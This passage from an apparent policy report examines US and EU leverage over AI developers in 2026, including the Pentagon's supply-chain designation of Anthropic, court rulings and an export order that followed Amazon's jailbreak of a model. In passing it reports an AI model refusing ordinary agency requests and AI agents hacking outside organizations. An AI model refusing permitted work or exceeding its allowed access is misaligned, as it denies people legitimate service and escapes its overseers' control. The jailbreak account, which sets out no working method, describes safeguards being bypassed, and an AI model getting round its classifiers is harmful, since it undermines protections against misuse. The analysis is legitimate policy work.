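| Nvidia | Agreed to invest up to $10 billion, helps fit Claude to its chips | End the investment and the joint engineering |

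Nvidia's position was the least clear, because many of its chips reach Anthropic through cloud providers. When Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft, its customer is Microsoft, even if Microsoft then rents them to Anthropic. Hegseth didn't define "commercial activity", so lawyers could only guess whether it included holding shares or selling through a middleman.

The six-month transition covered only Anthropic's service to the Pentagon and gave its suppliers no extra time. Anthropic would have lost its three largest cloud providers on the evening of February 27, and with them most of the machines that ran Claude for the public. The ban would also have undermined Hegseth's own requirement that Anthropic keep serving the military for up to six months, because Anthropic provided that service through partners' platforms and those partners could no longer have dealt with it.

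In the first section's model, a provider compares the expected punishment with the value of the customer. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion through 2028. Even if Microsoft had been certain to lose all $9 billion, that would have been less than the $30 billion Anthropic had promised to spend on its cloud. The comparison is crude, because these are sales rather than profits and Microsoft sells the government many other things. But it suggests that the threat of losing military cloud work was not enough on its own to make a hyperscaler comply.

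A weapons maker such as Lockheed Martin is in a different position, because it sells more than $50 billion of goods and services a year to the US government. If replacing Claude would have cost it a hypothetical $50 million, it should have dropped Claude to avoid any chance above 0.1% of losing that business.

### How suppliers and contractors responded

Lockheed Martin was the first to move, announcing in the days after Hegseth's post that it would follow the president's and the Pentagon's direction and look to other AI providers. Anthropic had not yet received any formal notice. Lockheed expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single provider.

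The cloud providers waited for the formal notice and then adopted Anthropic's narrow reading of the designation. Microsoft announced on March 5 that its lawyers had concluded it could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon. Google said the next day that it could still work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Amazon told its cloud customers that they could keep using Claude for everything except Pentagon work, and offered to help them find alternatives to Claude for that work. The statements mostly concerned sales of Claude, but no supplier is publicly known to have reduced Anthropic's compute.

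Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC shortly before the deadline that he hoped the Pentagon and Anthropic would work it out, but that it wouldn't be the end of the world if they didn't. Nvidia and Amazon belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that wrote to Hegseth on March 4. Without naming Anthropic, the group expressed concern about using a supply-chain designation in a procurement dispute and suggested that the Pentagon negotiate or choose another vendor.

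Microsoft went furthest, filing a brief on March 10 that urged the federal court in San Francisco to block the designation temporarily, arguing that contractors would otherwise have to rework products the military was already using. In the parallel case in Washington, none of the four suppliers filed in its own name. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists filings by four trade associations, which can criticize an important customer without any one member having to sign. A group of Google and OpenAI employees also filed in their personal capacities.

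Smaller companies were more worried. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked it about the ban. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no connection with the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

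On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to put AI on its classified networks. The companies agreed that the Pentagon could use their technology for lawful operational purposes. The Pentagon signed with Anthropic's main suppliers even though they were still doing business with Anthropic, which Hegseth's post had forbidden. A court had blocked the post by then. The agreements also gave the suppliers more to lose in any later dispute.

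### The government's case

Officials argued above all that elected leaders, not vendors, should decide how the military fights. In an April post quoted by MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Commanders can't easily wait for a company to answer a call, but Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its executives had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

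The government also cited past incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, though Anthropic worked to fix this. Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir. Michael said the inquiry made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

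In his original memorandum, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle. The government later dropped this claim because Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Instead, the government argued that Anthropic could train a hidden change into the next version. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but tests don't reliably reveal everything a model might do, and a military that refused all new versions would soon have outdated AI.

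That is a real difficulty, but it applies to every AI vendor, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on officials' claim that they could no longer trust a company that had insisted on limits beyond those set by law, questioned an operation and argued with them in the press.

The government also argued that canceling Anthropic's contracts alone would have left Claude in other contractors' products, while a designation covers those too. The government denied punishing Anthropic for its opinions. Officials said they would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly, and that they would hardly have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statement if his speech had been the problem.

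### The California rulings

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, because by law only the Washington appeals court can review decisions under section 4713. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could just stop using Claude. Michael called the decision "a disgrace".

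On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin found the motive in officials' own words. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum among the factors that had raised the risk. Anthropic had insisted on the same two limits for two years without anyone calling it a danger. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, a message he would be unlikely to send to a company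 he suspected of sabotage. The government took the continued talks as proof that speech was not the issue. Lin thought they showed instead that officials were content with Anthropic as a business partner but wanted to punish it publicly first.

She also found that Anthropic was not an "adversary" threatening covert sabotage, since it had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered, as section 3252 requires. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it himself while negotiating the contract. And the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process.

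The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and argued that he therefore could not have meant it literally. Lin called the ban a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on a target's business partners, and held that contractors had every reason to take it seriously. The Pentagon chooses its contractors freely, so it could enforce the ban without announcement by not renewing the contracts of those who ignored it. At the March hearing, its lawyers had declined to agree to an order blocking the ban.

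Under Lin's reading of Hegseth's order, Amazon, Google and Microsoft violated it for the four weeks before her injunction. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have punished any of them. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. It also rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not argued it fully enough.

### The appeals court's ruling

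The appeals court in Washington had been less sympathetic, refusing on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during the war with Iran. From April, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for anything else.

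The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied heavily on the wording of the 2018 law, under which a supply-chain risk exists if someone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skillful control, even without a bad motive, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude to deny a function when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

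Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which describe sabotage and deception, and that Congress did not have in mind a contractor that openly enforces its terms. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, one of the trade associations that had supported Anthropic, highlights her warning that the majority's definition would treat as a risk any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable, including whichever company replaced Anthropic if it ever objected to a use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had recorded the threats it had in mind.

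Henderson's textual argument seems stronger than the majority's. Almost all software restricts what its users can do, so the majority's definition would make nearly every software company a potential supply-chain risk. The majority's stronger argument is the practical one that if Claude refused a lawful order in combat, the consequences would be the same whether or not Anthropic had meant well.

The two courts partly avoided a direct conflict because they applied different statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which requires an adversary. But the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The majority in Washington concluded that officials had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and that its advocacy of AI regulation had not caused the exclusion. Lin also held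 that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The majority thought any error was harmless because the Pentagon sent its reasons on March 19, considered Anthropic's reply and rejected it on June 3.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained of receiving less procedural protection than the court requires for suspected foreign terrorist organizations. In August the court had required advance notice even for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. The full court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's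 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it cannot order contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that uses one set of software for all its customers may find eliminating them cheaper than proving which employees used Claude for which project.

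The ruling may also give the government more leverage over cloud providers. Section 4713 applies to "any person", and the majority's reasoning doesn't seem to limit it to AI developers. A cloud provider whose terms let it suspend a military customer for misuse can also "deny" a system's operation. The Pentagon could threaten to designate the provider itself, which would be a much larger punishment than losing one contract. Nobody has yet tested this reading in court.

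### Federal purchasing terms and resellers

Government agencies often buy AI from a cloud provider or another reseller, which signs the contract although it didn't build the model. The contract's terms determine whether the reseller is responsible for the developer's actions.

Hegseth's January memorandum covers every Pentagon contract "through which AI services are procured", so it includes contracts with resellers. A reseller that promises "any lawful use" of a model whose developer forbids some uses risks breaking its contract with either the Pentagon or the developer. The reseller can stop selling that model to the Pentagon or ask the developer to change its terms. Either way, it passes the government's demand on to the developer.

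In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and told officials to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defense companies. Such a clause would make a contractor responsible for keeping Claude out of its military work, including work it subcontracts, but not for anything else Anthropic did. Lin's injunction interrupted the measures based on section 3252, but the section 4713 designation still lets the Pentagon exclude subcontracts that use Claude for Pentagon work.

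A clause drafted by the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the catalogs that many civilian agencies buy from, would go much further. GSA removed Anthropic from its main catalog on the evening of February 27 and proposed the clause a week later. It would let agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose and bar the systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. It would also make the contractor responsible for the compliance of its "service providers", including developers that have no contract with the government. If Claude refused an agency's lawful request, the agency could hold the reseller in breach. After industry objected, GSA extended the comment period into April and left the clause out of the contract update that was meant to include it.

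Another set of terms comes from Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", which agencies had to build into their purchasing by March 2026. It requires contracts for large language models to include principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor violated these principles and didn't fix the problem, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model. A reseller could therefore owe that money because of how the developer trained the model.

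Some of the 2026 terms therefore make resellers answerable, but only for which models they use in Pentagon work, what uses they promise, and how a model they sell to an agency behaves. The GSA draft would extend this to a developer's general policies on use. None of these terms requires a cloud provider to stop renting compute to a developer. But a provider that could lose federal sales over a developer's policies has a reason to press the developer to change them, even if officials don't ask it to.

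## Amazon's warning and the export order on Anthropic's models, June 2026

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in two courts, the Commerce Department acted against it over the release of a new model. The department dealt with Anthropic directly rather than through its suppliers, but it acted a day after one of them, Amazon, warned officials.

### From launch to shutdown, June 9–12

Anthropic considered its Mythos models too good at hacking for general release. In April it gave an early version only to selected organizations, including Amazon and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On June 9, 2026, it released Mythos 5 to a small number of these partners and Fable 5 to the public, both built on a newer model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers related to hacking.

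By June 11, Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to word requests so that Fable did some security work the classifiers should have blocked. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could use the flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the next two days, relying mostly on unnamed sources. It reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call already scheduled on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. But a person familiar with Amazon's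 discussions told Politico that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*).

Officials called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said the officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Amodei then argued on three calls with senior officials that the jailbreak was narrow, but he did not persuade them. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m. no customer anywhere could use either model.

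### An export license for answering a prompt

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, the department's name for a license requirement addressed to a single company. It took effect immediately and required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story.

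Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. The second ground fits the order badly because the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the order also applied to Canadians and Britons.

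The Commerce Department also had to treat a model's reply to a user as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives only text, not the weights or source code. It also argues that the department has said since 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In three earlier advisory opinions, the department had also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export.

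The government could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model by collecting huge numbers of its replies and training another model on them. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters by analogy that a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its finished, machine-readable form, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover giving that form to a foreigner.

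The Senate sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act had also said that the department lacked authority over remote access. Lawfare, a legal publication, however, found the framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's designation. The legal case for the order was probably strongest for foreign employees with direct access to the model weights and weakest for ordinary customers. On June 23 one of those customers, Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, sued to strike down the order. The department withdrew the order a week later.

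### Why a rule about nationality became a general shutdown

The order left American citizens free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a person is and a payment card shows who pays, but neither shows the user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many requests also reach Claude through other companies' software or automated agents. In those cases, Anthropic may know which business sent a request but not who typed it.

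Shutting everyone out was the only certain way for Anthropic to comply. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic faced a threat of prosecution, so even a small error rate was dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic had blocked every foreign internet address but kept serving 50 million people in the United States, and that one in 25 of them was a foreign national without permanent residence. It would still have been giving two million people unlicensed access.

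A few hours earlier, officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down for everybody, and the order about foreigners had that result. Export law gives the department no obvious power to stop an American company from serving American citizens. It is not publicly known whether Lutnick foresaw that the order would take the models down for everybody.

### How serious the weakness was

Officials mainly feared that foreign intelligence services would use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. A White House official told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". Another official told Axios that a model this capable should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

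Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said publicly that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). An official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything and say officials initially gave it nothing specific to fix. One of them said the company had told the government several times when it planned to release Fable and that officials did not object.

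Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a lawyer's case for the order, which is that a cautious government stops the export first and settles the technical argument afterward. That makes sense if a few days of access could do lasting damage, since the theft of a capability, unlike a suspension, can't be reversed.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning it exposed one kind of behavior, whereas a universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company said no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable, though it expected someone eventually would. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of a narrow jailbreak set a standard that would stop all new releases by every frontier developer. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but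 under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

In tests Anthropic ran over the following two weeks, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

Anthropic was testing its own defense, but outsiders can try the models it named. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. About 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, but no published evidence supports this.

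Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak. Officials made the broader point that if Amazon could get past the safeguards within two days, hostile groups might soon find something worse. But that would justify holding back any model with similar abilities, however well its maker responded to one report, and the department let Fable return in less than three weeks.

### The return of Mythos and Fable, June 26–July 1

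Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and the two sides talked almost every day after that. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

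Mythos, the less restricted product, therefore came back first. It went to organizations that the government could name in advance, which also avoided the need to check each user's nationality. No such list existed for Fable, which was offered to the public. On the same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. He wrote in his letter, described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He said the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

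Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Fable passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The company promised to give government testers a significant amount of compute and earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to tell officials about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick's three terms are too general to show which of these promises he had required.

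Fable returned to Anthropic's own website, programming tools and developer platform on July 1. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon afterward, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic itself had turned the models off and then restored them, starting with its own services, so the delay is not evidence that the cloud providers had blocked Fable.

### Whether Amazon's call caused the order

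At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns when members asked about him. He said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and had not gone through an interagency review because none was required.

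Yet another explanation came from a person who told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already got into Mythos. The evidence for the main claims differs a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The government knew of Amazon's report before it issued the order | On the record from Anthropic. Sacks also described a warning from a "trusted partner" he did not name. |
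| Jassy personally told Bessent | Unnamed sources. Amazon says it doesn't discuss such conversations. |
| The government had asked Amazon for feedback | One unnamed source, in Politico |
| At least five other companies raised concerns | Unnamed sources, in Axios. No company has been publicly identified. |
| Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable | On the record from Sacks. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused a fix. |
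| A China-linked group had access to Mythos | One unnamed source. Anthropic says officials never raised it in their talks. |
| The NSA wanted export controls before Fable's release | The *Washington Post*, from unnamed sources |

The claim about other companies is hard to assess, even though several outlets reported it. Axios reported that at least five companies called officials, while Fox Business reported that five found a workaround, which is a different claim. The outlets may also have spoken to the same few officials, who had a reason to show that Amazon was not alone.

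If the *Post* is right about the NSA, Amazon's warning gave officials an occasion to do something part of the government already wanted. The *Post* had reported that Anthropic damaged officials' trust by extending Mythos access to about 50 more organizations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*, as the newspaper disclosed and Gizmodo pointed out. His ownership is a reason to want confirmation from another source, because the story makes Amazon look less responsible for the order.

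Amazon's report very probably triggered the order. The order came about a day after Jassy's reported conversation, and both sides connect it with the jailbreak. Kessler's denial does not rule this out, since a warning can prompt an evaluation. The report was probably not enough by itself, because officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable and would have had little reason to issue the order if Anthropic had agreed.

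### Amazon as an informant

Amazon did not cut Anthropic off. Lutnick addressed his order to Anthropic, and no cloud provider is publicly known to have received a similar letter or reduced Anthropic's compute. Nobody is known to have threatened Amazon either, so the first section's model, in which a supplier weighs punishment against a customer's value, doesn't apply. A government that can prosecute a developer for continuing to serve people doesn't need to go through the developer's cloud provider.

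In Kraakman's terms, Amazon acted as a whistleblower, although it reported a product flaw rather than misconduct. Under the 2023–2024 proposals, cloud providers would report what they learned from customers' use of their machines. Amazon's researchers instead tested a model that was already on sale, and any capable customer might have found the same weakness. Unlike most customers, though, Amazon's chief executive could get a Treasury secretary to listen the same day.

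The favorable view is that Amazon found a danger, told the developer, and then told the government. Amazon runs systems for a huge number of companies that hackers might attack, and if it had kept quiet before a serious attack, people would rightly have asked why. It also stood to lose from a shutdown, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold Claude. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that the problem extended to every frontier developer, which suggests he did not want only Anthropic punished.

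But Amazon also develops its own models and sells those of Anthropic's other competitors. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), cloud analyst David Linthicum says Amazon will often regard Anthropic as "the enemy", and Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, says a company that is behind isn't hurt much when the leader stumbles. Both are describing incentives. No public evidence shows that Jassy asked for the export order or expected it, and the known facts fit the favorable view at least as well.

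Whatever Jassy intended, his warning reached the government in a poor way. Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security company Veracode, says the normal practice is to tell the maker and let it issue a fix. Urgent dangers may justify telling the government as well, and the Commerce Department has a center that tests frontier models and already worked with Anthropic. A written report to that center, copied to Anthropic, would have let the company answer the evidence before a cabinet secretary acted on it. Testers could also have checked the finding on its merits, so a rival's possible motives would have mattered less.

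Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak would score low if weaker models could already do what it makes possible, which Anthropic says was true of the one Amazon found. The scale is voluntary, so a supplier could still call the Treasury about a jailbreak without rating it first.

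## What governments outside the United States can demand of suppliers, 2025–2026

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers in Paris and Tokyo lost access too, although the order came only from the US government. Few other governments have that much power over a frontier developer. Most deal with models that foreign companies train in foreign data centers on foreign-designed chips. To pressure a supplier, they must first find something it owns or sells that they can reach.

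### Farrell and Newman's hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard explanation of why some states can exert so much power abroad. International networks tend to grow unevenly, because a newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. As a result, a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and most of those hubs are in a few countries. A state with legal authority over a hub can make it hand over information about its users (the "panopticon effect") or shut users out (the "chokepoint effect").

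One example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed records that SWIFT kept in an American data center and used them to trace terrorist money. In 2012, with strong US encouragement, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

Farrell and Newman argue that legal authority over a hub isn't enough unless a state also has suitable domestic institutions and norms, such as an agency with the power to give the order. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage gained from a position in the network, so a state may benefit without disconnecting anyone.

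The theory of weaponised interdependence fits compute well. American law lets investigators demand data that American cloud providers hold abroad, and American sanctions contributed to Microsoft's dispute over the International Criminal Court. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) applies the theory to cloud data centers and concludes that both the United States and China have shown they can use their hubs this way.

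*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, separates three kinds of control a country can have: data centers on its territory, companies that own data centers, and companies that design the chips. The United States has all three. The United Arab Emirates has the first and is trying to get more of the second. Manufacturing also gives the Netherlands and Taiwan leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC. But small states use this leverage cautiously. Taiwan announced limits on chip sales to South Africa in September 2025, in a dispute over its office there, and suspended them within days.

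### Why a local demand is easier to enforce

In the first section's model, a foreign government's threat is weak because the government can usually punish only the cloud provider's local business. Suppose, using invented values, that this business is worth $3 billion, the developer is worth $10 billion to the provider worldwide, and 5% of the $10 billion comes from users in the country.

| Demand | Customer value lost | Legal and reputational cost | Provider complies if it puts the chance of punishment above |
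|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the developer's service inside the country | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | 20% |
| Stop the developer's training abroad | $10 billion | $1 billion | No chance is high enough |

A provider might therefore agree to block a chatbot in one country, but leave that country if told to close the developer's account everywhere. The provider's home government would probably also object to the second demand. Russia got Apple and Google to remove a voting app, which fits the first row because the app mattered only to Russian voters.

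### The European Union

The European Commission has direct powers over developers that sell in the EU. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and test a model. It can also ask "providers" to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The Act uses "provider" to mean the developer, not the company that rents it compute. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Refusing to carry out an Article 93 request is one of the grounds for a fine.

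The Commission began using its powers quickly. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the Commission had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had questioned both companies about AI agents that had hacked outside organizations (Bot Mutiny (2026), *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*).

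Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market, and OpenAI's agents were in a test environment. The AI Office also has few people for this work, with 36 in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the EU has the institutions but can't observe what happens inside the hubs.

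According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A recall would therefore end a model's sale in Europe, but the developer could keep training its successor in Texas. The EU can influence that training only by setting conditions for later sale. For example, it expects developers to respect European copyright rules wherever they train. A developer that gives up the European market can ignore those conditions.

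None of these powers is aimed at a cloud provider that serves a developer in breach, but two other laws might reach one.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Could it reach a cloud provider for serving a non-compliant developer? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, powers over models | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | No, they apply to the developer |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Added in July 2026 | Possibly, as a last resort |
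| Digital Markets Act | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds provisionally found to be covered | No, its purpose is competition |
| Data Act | Applies since September 2025 | No, it helps customers switch clouds |
| Digital Services Act | Fully applicable since February 2024 | Possibly, after a report of illegal content |

The power in *Article 75a* of the EU AI Act comes from a product-safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which was written largely with dangerous goods in mind. Under *Article 75* of the Act, it applies mainly to AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, so it would cover ChatGPT or the Claude app. If nothing else can eliminate a serious risk, an authority may first order the removal of content about the product from a website or app, or a warning to users. If that fails, it may require "information society service providers" to restrict access to the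 site or app.

EU law defines information society services broadly enough to include most paid online services. A cloud provider that hosts a chatbot's website seems to qualify, so the AI Office could perhaps order Amazon to block European access to it. But the clause covers what users see, so it would not let the office stop a training run, even one in an Irish data center. It is also untested against a cloud provider, and a court might limit it to ordinary web hosts and internet access companies. The 2019 regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though authorities can skip this period in an emergency.

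A cloud provider that sells a developer's models in its own catalog could count as a distributor, and national authorities can order distributors to take unsafe products off the market. A company that only rents out the machines is not a distributor.

The Commission may soon gain much more power over cloud providers, though for a different purpose. In June it took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their entrenched users and high switching costs. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a final decision would come in November but might slip. By early December there was no public sign of one.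 If designated, the companies would have six months to comply.

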